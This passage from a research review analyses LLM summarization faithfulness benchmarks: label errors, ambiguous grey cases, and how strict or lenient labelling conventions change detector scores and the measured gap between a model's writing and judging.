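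The checking process may also have favoured the LLMs. The researchers read an LLM's explanation before deciding, and GPT-4o mini had already discarded the weaker explanations. In StorySumm, workers shown errors suggested by GPT-4 accepted some that the researchers later rejected. If all four LLMs made the same mistake as the original annotators, nobody reviewed the label. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may remain. They could estimate how many by having people label a random sample of the unreviewed items without seeing any LLM's explanation.

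### Ambiguous sentences about council meetings

Koupaee and colleagues looked for ambiguity without first checking whether a detector disagreed with the label. They call a summary ambiguous if it has more than one correct interpretation given the source and those interpretations lead to different verdicts on faithfulness. The linguists and experts used a list of 16 types of ambiguity and marked 131 of the 770 council-meeting sentences (17%) as ambiguous. The examples in the table come from the instructions to the linguists.

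| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | Deduction, inference from common sense, inference from values, other | The source announces a street festival on 2 and 3 February. The summary says some streets will be closed on those days. |
| Meaning | More general term, more specific term, paraphrase, ambiguous grammar, ambiguous word, vagueness, no clear claim, other | Restaurants must show calories on their menus. The summary says they must "post" calorie counts, which could mean online. |
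| Context | Lost context, merged facts, other | An expert describes a hypothetical cyberattack. The summary reports it as a warning. |
| Other | Anything else that makes a sentence hard to check | A plain red painting sells for $3 million. The summary calls the price "outrageously high". |

The most common types were inference from common sense (30 cases), deduction (29) and merged facts (28). The counts for all types add up to 155, more than the number of ambiguous sentences, perhaps because some sentences belong to several types. Implicit reasoning is the largest group by these counts, whereas context is the largest in the published percentages.

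The linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. Their kappa was about 0.40, not much higher than the 0.34 Tang and colleagues reported for faithfulness labels on summaries of council meetings. It rose to about 0.73 after the experts settled each case. As with VeriGray's labels, annotators still have to decide where the doubtful category begins.

The instructions are also broader than the definition, because they cover how easily someone could check a sentence, and a sentence can be hard to check even when it has a clear answer. In another example, a council increases library funding and postpones a decision on longer park hours, but the summary says it extended library hours. This is false on any reasonable reading, but the instructions present it as ambiguous because it merges two facts. If the linguists followed such examples, filtering out ambiguous sentences also removed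 some real errors that are hard to detect.

### Scores before and after filtering

Koupaee and colleagues tested several detectors built on Llama 3 70B. The simplest prompts the model once to judge whether a summary is faithful. In their own method, MADISSE, two copies of the model start by arguing that the summary is faithful and two that it is unfaithful. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and further copies settle any remaining disagreement. The best versions run three separate debates and combine the results.

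| Method, on whole summaries before filtering | False alarms | Errors missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 6.6% | 57.1% | 68.2% |
| Three debates, majority verdict | 12.5% | 32.7% | 77.4% |

When the researchers removed the ambiguous cases, every method agreed more closely with the gold labels, and the debate method improved slightly more than the others. False alarms and missed errors both fell. The gap in false alarms between the debate method and the simpler ones also narrowed, which suggests that some of the extra false alarms were disagreements over ambiguous cases.

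By a rough calculation, removing ambiguous sentences could raise a detector's score by about five points without making the detector any better. The one-question method had a balanced accuracy of 75.6% on single sentences. If it was only guessing on the 17% that were ambiguous, and these had the same mix of labels as the rest, its score on the others would be (75.6 − 0.17 × 50) / 0.83 = 80.8%. The real gain would be larger if the detector usually disagreed with the label on ambiguous sentences, and smaller if it usually agreed.

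These results don't establish that ambiguity itself caused the errors, because removing any group of difficult sentences would raise the scores. A better test would compare this improvement with the one from removing an equal number of unambiguous sentences that annotators found just as hard.

Automatic filters are not yet good enough to replace the linguists. Koupaee and colleagues asked Llama 3 the same faithfulness question 41 times and treated a nearly even split between its answers as a sign of ambiguity. This method had a balanced accuracy of 52.0%, barely better than guessing. The model therefore seems to give mostly the same answer each time in many ambiguous cases, as a detector with a consistent convention would.

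The best filter, a model given the debate arguments and the list of types, reached 71.4% accuracy. If it is equally accurate on ambiguous and clear sentences, it would remove about 94 of the 131 ambiguous sentences and 183 of the 639 clear ones.

### Missed errors in AggreFact

Laban and colleagues had earlier checked AggreFact and found errors in summaries labelled consistent, the opposite of most mistakes corrected in the 14-benchmark study. They looked at 101 summaries that the benchmark labels consistent but GPT-4 had called inconsistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 correctly identified at least one error. The paper gives the mislabelled share of the benchmark as at least 6% in one place and over 7% in another.

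The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they searched different parts of the benchmark. Laban and colleagues looked for errors among summaries labelled consistent, but didn't check whether the summaries labelled inconsistent were labelled correctly.

This one-sided search also makes the corrected labels unsuitable for ranking GPT-4 against other detectors. GPT-4 originally had a balanced accuracy of 73.6%, slightly below the 76.0% of DAE, an older specialized detector. If the benchmark contained about 330 unfaithful and 786 faithful summaries, as the version used by Koupaee and colleagues did, and the score treats them as one set, relabelling the 80 summaries would raise GPT-4's score to about 82%. Relabelling could only raise the score, because the researchers reviewed only GPT-4's apparent false alarms. Some of DAE's apparent false alarms may also have been correct, but nobody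 reviewed those.

### Avoiding doubtful cases from the start

After finding these errors, Laban and colleagues designed SummEdits, their benchmark of slightly edited summaries, so that different annotators would assign the same labels. The same annotator checks each original summary, discards any that are inconsistent or badly written, and then labels the edited versions, so they already know the source when they label.

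For example, one summary describes a way to train image generators when data is "limited". Changing "limited" to "abundant" makes the summary inconsistent, while changing "novel" to "new" does not. Annotators only have to judge the edit, so labels cost about one twentieth as much as in earlier benchmarks.

Some of the high agreement between annotators comes from the choice of material. The annotator has already rejected summaries with problems, and the benchmark is meant to exclude borderline edits so that it needs only two labels. Much of the doubt in ordinary summaries comes from inferences, merged facts and missing context, whereas swapping a word for its opposite usually has an obvious effect. Still, the annotator labelled as consistent an edit that changes "forced" to "instructed" in a sentence about European Commission staff having to delete TikTok from their work devices. A strict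 reader could object that being instructed is weaker than being forced.

SummEdits is therefore a good test of whether a detector can find small but definite errors. GPT-4 scored 8 percentage points below estimated human performance when the benchmark appeared in 2023, and doubtful labels are unlikely to explain much of that difference. But a high score would not show how a detector handles claims that careful readers disagree about.

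### Comparing detectors on uncorrected labels

Many studies use existing labels as they are. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets that the 14-benchmark study also drew on. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B, a version of MiniCheck, had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different items. Godbole and Jia split one dataset into four, making 14 in total. On 5 of these, fewer than half of the items flagged by at least one of the two detectors were flagged by both.

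Wrong gold labels can't explain this result, because the overlap depends only on the detectors' answers. Grey cases can explain some of it. Suppose two detectors flag the same 15 clear errors, and the stricter one also flags 20 grey cases. The overlap is then 15 / 35 = 43%, even though the detectors agree on every clear error.

The study's estimates of summarizers' error rates depend on the labels. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences for every summarizer, by up to 12.9 percentage points. The largest difference for whole summaries was 29.8 points. Two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the error rates, although all five detectors had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%.

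If the labels count grey cases as unsupported, a lenient detector will appear to underestimate the error rate even if it catches every clear error. This may be happening here. When Seo and colleagues cleaned a sample of 100 items from the same interview dataset, the number labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 31, and they classed 13 of the 100 as ambiguous.

Godbole and Jia say in their limitations section that they assume the human labels are highly accurate and have little ambiguity. They add that their results could be misleading otherwise, and they leave that question to later work. Their advice to report false alarms and missed errors separately is sound even if the assumption is wrong, because balanced accuracy can hide a difference in leniency.

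### What clean benchmarks say about ordinary summaries

A score on clear cases is useful because it measures how well a detector recognizes errors that careful people agree on. Ding and colleagues similarly left out the "not sure" sentences in their main test of GPT-5. But someone who uses a detector on ordinary summaries will also get verdicts on doubtful cases.

Cleaning can remove a large part of the original material. Before their main check, Seo and colleagues had an LLM discard statements that were unclear on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. In a test on 100 random sentences each from the interview summaries and the council-meeting summaries, the LLM discarded 71 from each set. The filter was deliberately strict, so many of those sentences may have been clear enough in context. The researchers found that about 16% of items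 were ambiguous or mislabelled, but they warn that this figure shouldn't be applied to the original datasets.

Filtering by whole summary removes even more. The council-meeting summaries average 2.9 sentences each. If 17% of sentences are ambiguous and they occur at random, dropping every summary that contains one would remove about 42% of the summaries (1 − 0.83^2.9). The remaining summaries would also tend to be shorter.

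Researchers can report both the clear score and how often a detector accepts doubtful items, without assigning those items a correct label. Users can then combine the two figures according to their own convention. The table does this for the 14-benchmark study, in which 9.1% of the items were ambiguous. It treats macro F1 as accuracy, so the last two columns are approximate.

| Detector | Score on clear items | Ambiguous items accepted | Overall score, strict convention | Overall score, lenient convention |
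|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0 | 56% | 82 | 83 |
| o1 | 85.4 | 86% | 79 | 85 |
| MiniCheck | 81.2 | 56% | 78 | 79 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 are nearly tied on clear items, but Claude leads by about three points under the strict convention and o1 leads by about two under the lenient one. If 17% of the items were ambiguous, as in the council-meeting data, and o1 still accepted the same share of them, its overall scores under the two conventions would differ by 12 points.

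## Can the labelling convention create or hide a gap between writing and judging?

Changing the labelling convention usually changes a model's writing and judging scores by different amounts. A model can therefore look better at judging than at writing under one convention and worse under another, even though the sentences it wrote and the sentences it flagged are the same under both.

### The two scores as formulas

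Suppose a fraction *a* of a model's summary sentences are clearly faithful, *g* are grey and *u* are clearly unfaithful. The model then judges its own sentences. It passes clearly faithful ones at rate *t*, and flags grey ones at rate *h* and clearly unfaithful ones at rate *s*.

Generation success is the share of sentences that count as faithful. Plain accuracy is the share on which the judge's verdict matches the label.

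| | Strict | Lenient | Grey cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation success | a | a + g | a / (a + u) |
| Plain accuracy | at + gh + us | at + g(1 − h) + us | (at + us) / (a + u) |
| Balanced accuracy | ½[t + (gh + us) / (g + u)] | ½[(at + g(1 − h)) / (a + g) + s] | ½(t + s) |

The strict convention gives the judge credit for flagging grey sentences, and the lenient convention gives it credit for passing them.

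This worked example uses a = 0.78, g = 0.16 and u = 0.06, which are roughly the shares that Ding and colleagues found in GPT-5's summaries. The judge's rates are invented, with t = 0.95, s = 0.8 and h either 0.2 or 0.7. In the table, the "plain gap" is plain accuracy minus generation success, in percentage points.

| | Strict | Lenient | Grey cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation success | 78.0% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
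| Plain accuracy, h = 0.2 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| Plain gap, h = 0.2 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Plain accuracy, h = 0.7 | 90.1% | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| Plain gap, h = 0.7 | +12.1 | −10.3 | +1.1 |

A researcher using strict labels would conclude that the model judges better than it writes, while one using lenient labels would conclude the opposite.

### Why the sign changes

A judge that passes every sentence is right about the faithful ones and wrong about the rest, so its plain accuracy equals generation success under any labelling convention. The plain gap therefore measures only how much more accurate a judge is than one that passes everything. Each correct flag adds to the gap and each false alarm subtracts from it.

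Out of 1,000 sentences, the judge with h = 0.2 flags 48 clearly unfaithful ones, 39 clearly faithful ones and 32 grey ones. Under the strict convention, 80 of these flags are right and 39 are wrong, for a net gain of 41 sentences, or 4.1 points. Under the lenient convention, 48 are right and 71 are wrong, for a net loss of 23.

In symbols, the plain gap is

us − a(1 − t) + gh under the strict convention, and

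us − a(1 − t) − gh under the lenient one.

The gap is positive only if more than half of the judge's flags are right. That is useful to know about a judge, but it is a much narrower finding than "the model judges better than it writes".

The plain gap has opposite signs under the two conventions whenever gh is larger than the absolute value of us − a(1 − t). In the example, us − a(1 − t) is 0.9 points, so the signs differ if the judge flags more than 5.6% of the grey sentences. If the judge flags none of them, the plain gap is +0.9 points under both conventions, because moving from strict to lenient labels raises both the judge's accuracy and the writing score by 16 points.

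The gap also can't exceed the writer's error rate, so even a perfect judge could gain only 22 points under the strict convention and 6 under the lenient one. A model that wrote only faithful sentences could never have a positive plain gap, however well it judged.

### The baseline of balanced accuracy

Researchers more often report balanced accuracy. Subtracting generation success from it gives different results for the same verdicts.

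| | Strict | Lenient | Grey cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, h = 0.2 | 65.7% | 86.2% | 87.5% |
| Minus generation success | −12.3 | −7.8 | −5.4 |
| Balanced accuracy, h = 0.7 | 83.9% | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Minus generation success | +5.9 | −12.0 | −5.4 |

With h = 0.2 and strict labels, the model judges 4.1 points better than it writes by plain accuracy, but 12.3 points worse by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives the unfaithful class half the weight, and under strict labels 16 of every 22 sentences in that class are grey, so a judge that marks most grey sentences as faithful loses many points.

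The different baselines also distort the comparison. A judge that passes every summary has a gap of −28 points with strict labels and −44 with lenient ones, although its judging is the same in both cases. This distortion can also favour the judge. If only 30% of a model's summaries were faithful, a judge that tossed coins would appear to judge 20 points better than the model writes.

Excluding grey cases makes h irrelevant, so the result no longer depends on whether the judge shares the labellers' convention. But the result then covers only 84% of what the model wrote, and the two baselines still differ.

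### Different instructions for the writer and the judge

How often a judge flags grey sentences depends on the model. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which studies short highlights generated from hotel descriptions and reviews, reports that LLM judges systematically mark too many or too few errors, depending on the model.

The judge's prompt also matters. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to o1's prompt, the share of ambiguous items it flagged rose from 14% to 40%. If h changed by that much in this report's worked example, the plain gap would rise from +3.1 to +7.3 under the strict convention and fall from −1.3 to −5.5 under the lenient one. The items Seo and colleagues used were not typical grey cases, but the calculation shows that a longer prompt can change the gap by several points even when the writer's summaries stay the same.

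A researcher can also hold the writer and the judge to different standards by accident. Suppose the researcher tells a model to summarize the news item about the Forth Bridge using only the text provided, and the model breaks this instruction by adding that the bridge first opened in 1890. The researcher then asks the model whether the summary is accurate, without mentioning outside knowledge. The model can reasonably say yes, because the date is correct. Strict labels would count the addition as a failure of writing and the approval as a failure of judging, although the researcher never told the judge that the summary had to use only the text provided.

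Ding and colleagues come closer to matching the instructions for writers and judges. They tell writers to use only the passage, and they give judges a separate answer for sentences that need outside knowledge. But they also tell judges that a summary may state something more weakly than the document, never more strongly, and they give writers no such rule about certainty. A model that changes "may have caused" to "caused" when writing therefore breaks a rule that it sees only when judging.

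The fairest comparison would give the writer and the judge the same written rule and label the sentences by that rule. A model might still follow the rule better in one role than in the other, but that difference would reflect something about the model.

### Choosing between a model's own summaries

Saunders and colleagues avoid the mismatched baselines by having the judge choose between two summaries by the same model. They prefer this to accuracy for two reasons. Models of different sizes produce different shares of flawed summaries, so their accuracy scores are hard to compare. A judge can also reach high accuracy by recognizing which questions are difficult, even if it can't tell a good answer to a question from a bad one.

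A simplified version shows what this does to the worked example. The model writes two versions of each sentence independently, and the judge picks the one that it passes. If both get the same verdict, it picks at random. If G is generation success and B is balanced accuracy, choosing raises success by

G(1 − G)(2B − 1).

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Success without choosing | 78.0% | 94.0% |
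| Success after choosing, h = 0.2 | 83.4% | 98.1% |
| Gain | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| Success after choosing, h = 0.7 | 89.6% | 97.6% |
| Gain | +11.6 | +3.6 |

The gain is now positive under both conventions, and it is zero for a judge that passes everything. Its sign depends only on whether the judge's balanced accuracy is above 50%. Its size still differs between conventions, by a factor of three when h = 0.7. The sign can also differ if the judge mostly flags grey sentences and misses the real errors, because its balanced accuracy may then fall below 50% under the lenient convention.

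Saunders and colleagues used a judge that gives a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Choosing by score consistently helped, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. They also tested choosing by a model's critiques, its written explanations of what is wrong with a summary. The model critiques both summaries, people check whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the summary with the less serious flaw wins. This also improved on the average summary, but by less than choosing by score did. The difference stayed about the same for larger models.

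Saunders and colleagues suggest that the models may detect flaws they don't put into words, or that a judge might recognize the style of labellers who tend to write flawed answers. The labelling convention could also explain the gap. The judge was trained on labellers' verdicts, so it could learn which doubtful cases they usually reject. A critique, however, has to persuade a person that a particular doubtful phrase is a flaw, and another person might dismiss the same critique as trivial. Saunders and colleagues report that some critiques were unimportant or nit-picky, and that labellers agreed on only about 75% of comparisons, for both critiques and answers.

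These experiments also measured overall summary quality, which is broader than faithfulness. In one example, a story ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." A summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique labelled as helpful is that the summary should mention a video game, and the revised summary does. The printed extract of the story never calls Minecraft a video game, so a strict annotator could count the improvement as an unsupported addition.

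Comparing two summaries avoids having to draw a line between faithful and unfaithful, but people still have to decide whether an addition makes a summary better or worse. The positive gap that Saunders and colleagues found would probably remain under strict faithfulness labels if most of the flaws their judge detected were clear errors. They don't report what share of the flaws were doubtful, so readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain.

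### GPT-5 in VeriGray

More recent studies score the same LLM as both a writer and a judge of summaries, but none discussed here reports the gap between writing and judging under both labelling conventions. Two of them publish figures detailed enough to estimate how the gap would change under the other convention.

GPT-5's balanced accuracy at judging, 82.5%, leaves out the "not sure" sentences. With those left out, about 92.9% of the sentences GPT-5 wrote were faithful, so the gap (judging minus writing) is −10.4 points. However, the judging score covers sentences by all the models in the benchmark, not only GPT-5's.

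As a judge, GPT-5 flagged 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences, which implies that it passed 94.0% of the faithful ones. The formulas give the gap under each convention, assuming GPT-5 judges its own sentences equally well. Ding and colleagues don't publish the share of "not sure" sentences that GPT-5 flagged, so the table uses an assumed value of 20%.

| | Strict | Lenient | "Not sure" excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
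| Generation success | 78.0% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy minus success | −14.0 | −12.7 | −10.4 |
| Plain accuracy minus success | +2.8 | −3.6 | −0.5 |

By balanced accuracy, GPT-5 looks worse at judging than at writing under every convention. Under the strict convention, this would change only if GPT-5 flagged more than 59% of the "not sure" sentences. The published ranking loss suggests that it flags at most about 40% of them, as long as it flags implicitly supported sentences at least as often as explicitly supported ones. The gap therefore probably stays negative under any of the conventions, although part of it comes from the 50% baseline.

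The sign of the plain gap can depend on the labelling convention. The gap is negative under the lenient convention whatever share of the "not sure" sentences GPT-5 flags, but positive under the strict convention if GPT-5 flags more than 2.6% of them.

### GPT-4o in FaithBench

Bao and colleagues scored GPT-4o as a judge under only one of their three rules, the one that counts questionable and unwanted summaries as hallucinated. In the 2024 preprint, 47.5% of GPT-4o's summaries were acceptable under that rule, and its balanced accuracy as a judge was 56.3%, a gap of +8.8 points.

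The preprint also reports a macro F1 of 40.75% for GPT-4o as a judge. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies that GPT-4o flagged about 17% of the hallucinated summaries and 4% of the others. We can then calculate the range of scores it could have had under the other two rules, depending on which summaries it flagged.

| Labels counted as unfaithful | GPT-4o's acceptable summaries | Its balanced accuracy | Gap |
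|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 60.7% | At most about 58% | −2 or lower |
| Unwanted and questionable | 47.5% | 56.3% | +8.8 |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 34.4% | About 54% to 58% | About +20 to +24 |

Under the most lenient rule, the gap between writing and judging changes sign, even if every hallucinated summary that GPT-4o flagged contained unwanted content. Most of this change comes from the writing score, which moves by 26 points, while the judging score stays a little above chance.

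The positive gap in the middle row would be a poor reason to trust GPT-4o as a judge, because the model missed about five out of six hallucinated summaries. GPT-4o was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which passages the benchmark includes. This selection probably lowered its judging score, and difficult passages probably lowered its writing score too.

Tamber and colleagues later scored GPT-4o as a judge on the 750-summary version of the benchmark without the questionable and benign summaries. With the same prompt template, its balanced accuracy was 62.5%. About 45% of the remaining summaries that GPT-4o wrote were consistent by the worst label any annotator gave, so the gap is roughly +17 points. This estimate is rough because Tamber and colleagues used majority labels, which are slightly more favourable to the writer.

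GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose to 79.5% when the prompt included FaithJudge's annotated summaries of the same passage, which would double the gap to about +34 points. The annotations show where summaries of that passage tend to go wrong and illustrate the annotators' labelling convention. GPT-4o had neither kind of help when it wrote its own summaries, so the larger gap doesn't show that it is naturally much better at judging than at writing.

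### Newer models as writers and judges

The most recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarize Chinese literature, research papers, groups of news articles, academic talks and European Union laws. The models then rated one another's summaries and the human-written ones from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and three other qualities. Crowd workers rated the summaries on the same qualities and scale.

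To check the judges, the researchers measured how often each model agreed with most people about which of two summaries of the same source was more faithful. Agreement ranged from 73.4% for Gemini to 82.5% for GPT-5.4. These figures can't be subtracted from the models' writing scores because they are on different scales. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, and the writing scores are ratings or shares of supported claims.

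The writing scores depend on the labelling convention. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and check each one. When the methods could use only the source, the human-written summaries scored 6.3 to 6.5 points above the models' average on four of the datasets. But on SciNews, which pairs research papers with articles for general readers, the human summaries scored 68.9% and the models averaged 74.1%. When the methods could also use web pages, the human SciNews summaries scored higher than the models'.

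Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to accurate background that human writers add for readers who aren't scientists. The instructions support this reading, since the SciNews prompt invited explanations of technical terms while the other four prompts forbade information from outside the source. A source-only check therefore penalized SciNews writers for doing what the prompt encouraged. In a sample of 24, crowd workers rated the original SciNews articles 0.37 points more faithful than the models' summaries, so they seem to have tolerated the additions or failed to notice them.

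One weakness is that GPT-5.4 checked the claims in all four methods. If it applies a lenient standard for what a source supports, that affects all the scores, including those for its own summaries.

The study also shows why a judge's score on other models' summaries may not apply to its own summaries. The table shows how much higher human summaries were rated for faithfulness, on average, than each model's summaries.

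| Model | Lead when the other four models judge | Lead when the model's own ratings are included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Each model gives only one of the five ratings, so its own rating must differ from the average of the other four by five times the change in the lead. Claude's ratings favoured its own summaries by about 1.2 points more than the other judges' ratings did, and Kimi's by about 0.3 points more.

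This may be favouritism, but using the same convention to write and to judge would have the same effect. A model that considers "their son" a fair inference about a child in a conversation may write it in a summary and then accept it when judging. In the formulas, h would be lower for the model's own sentences than for other models' sentences. The gaps calculated above for GPT-5 and GPT-4o use judging scores on summaries from many models, so they could be wrong for this reason.

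Liu and colleagues also had each model review its own draft for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, then write a new version. People compared both the original and the revised summaries with human ones, which comes closer to measuring writing and judging on one scale. For faithfulness, they preferred the human summary 68% of the time before revision and 64% after. But the figure fell almost as far, to 65%, when the models instead listed the main claims and their evidence before writing. Most of the small improvement may therefore come from extra preparation rather than an ability to recognize errors.

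Whether that improvement would hold under another convention depends on what the models removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models tended to drop content they were uncertain about. Deleting a false claim makes a summary more faithful under either convention, but deleting a true addition or a reasonable inference does so only under the strict one.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to both write and judge Arabic summaries, with and without length limits. The writers' scores therefore depend on each judge's labelling convention.
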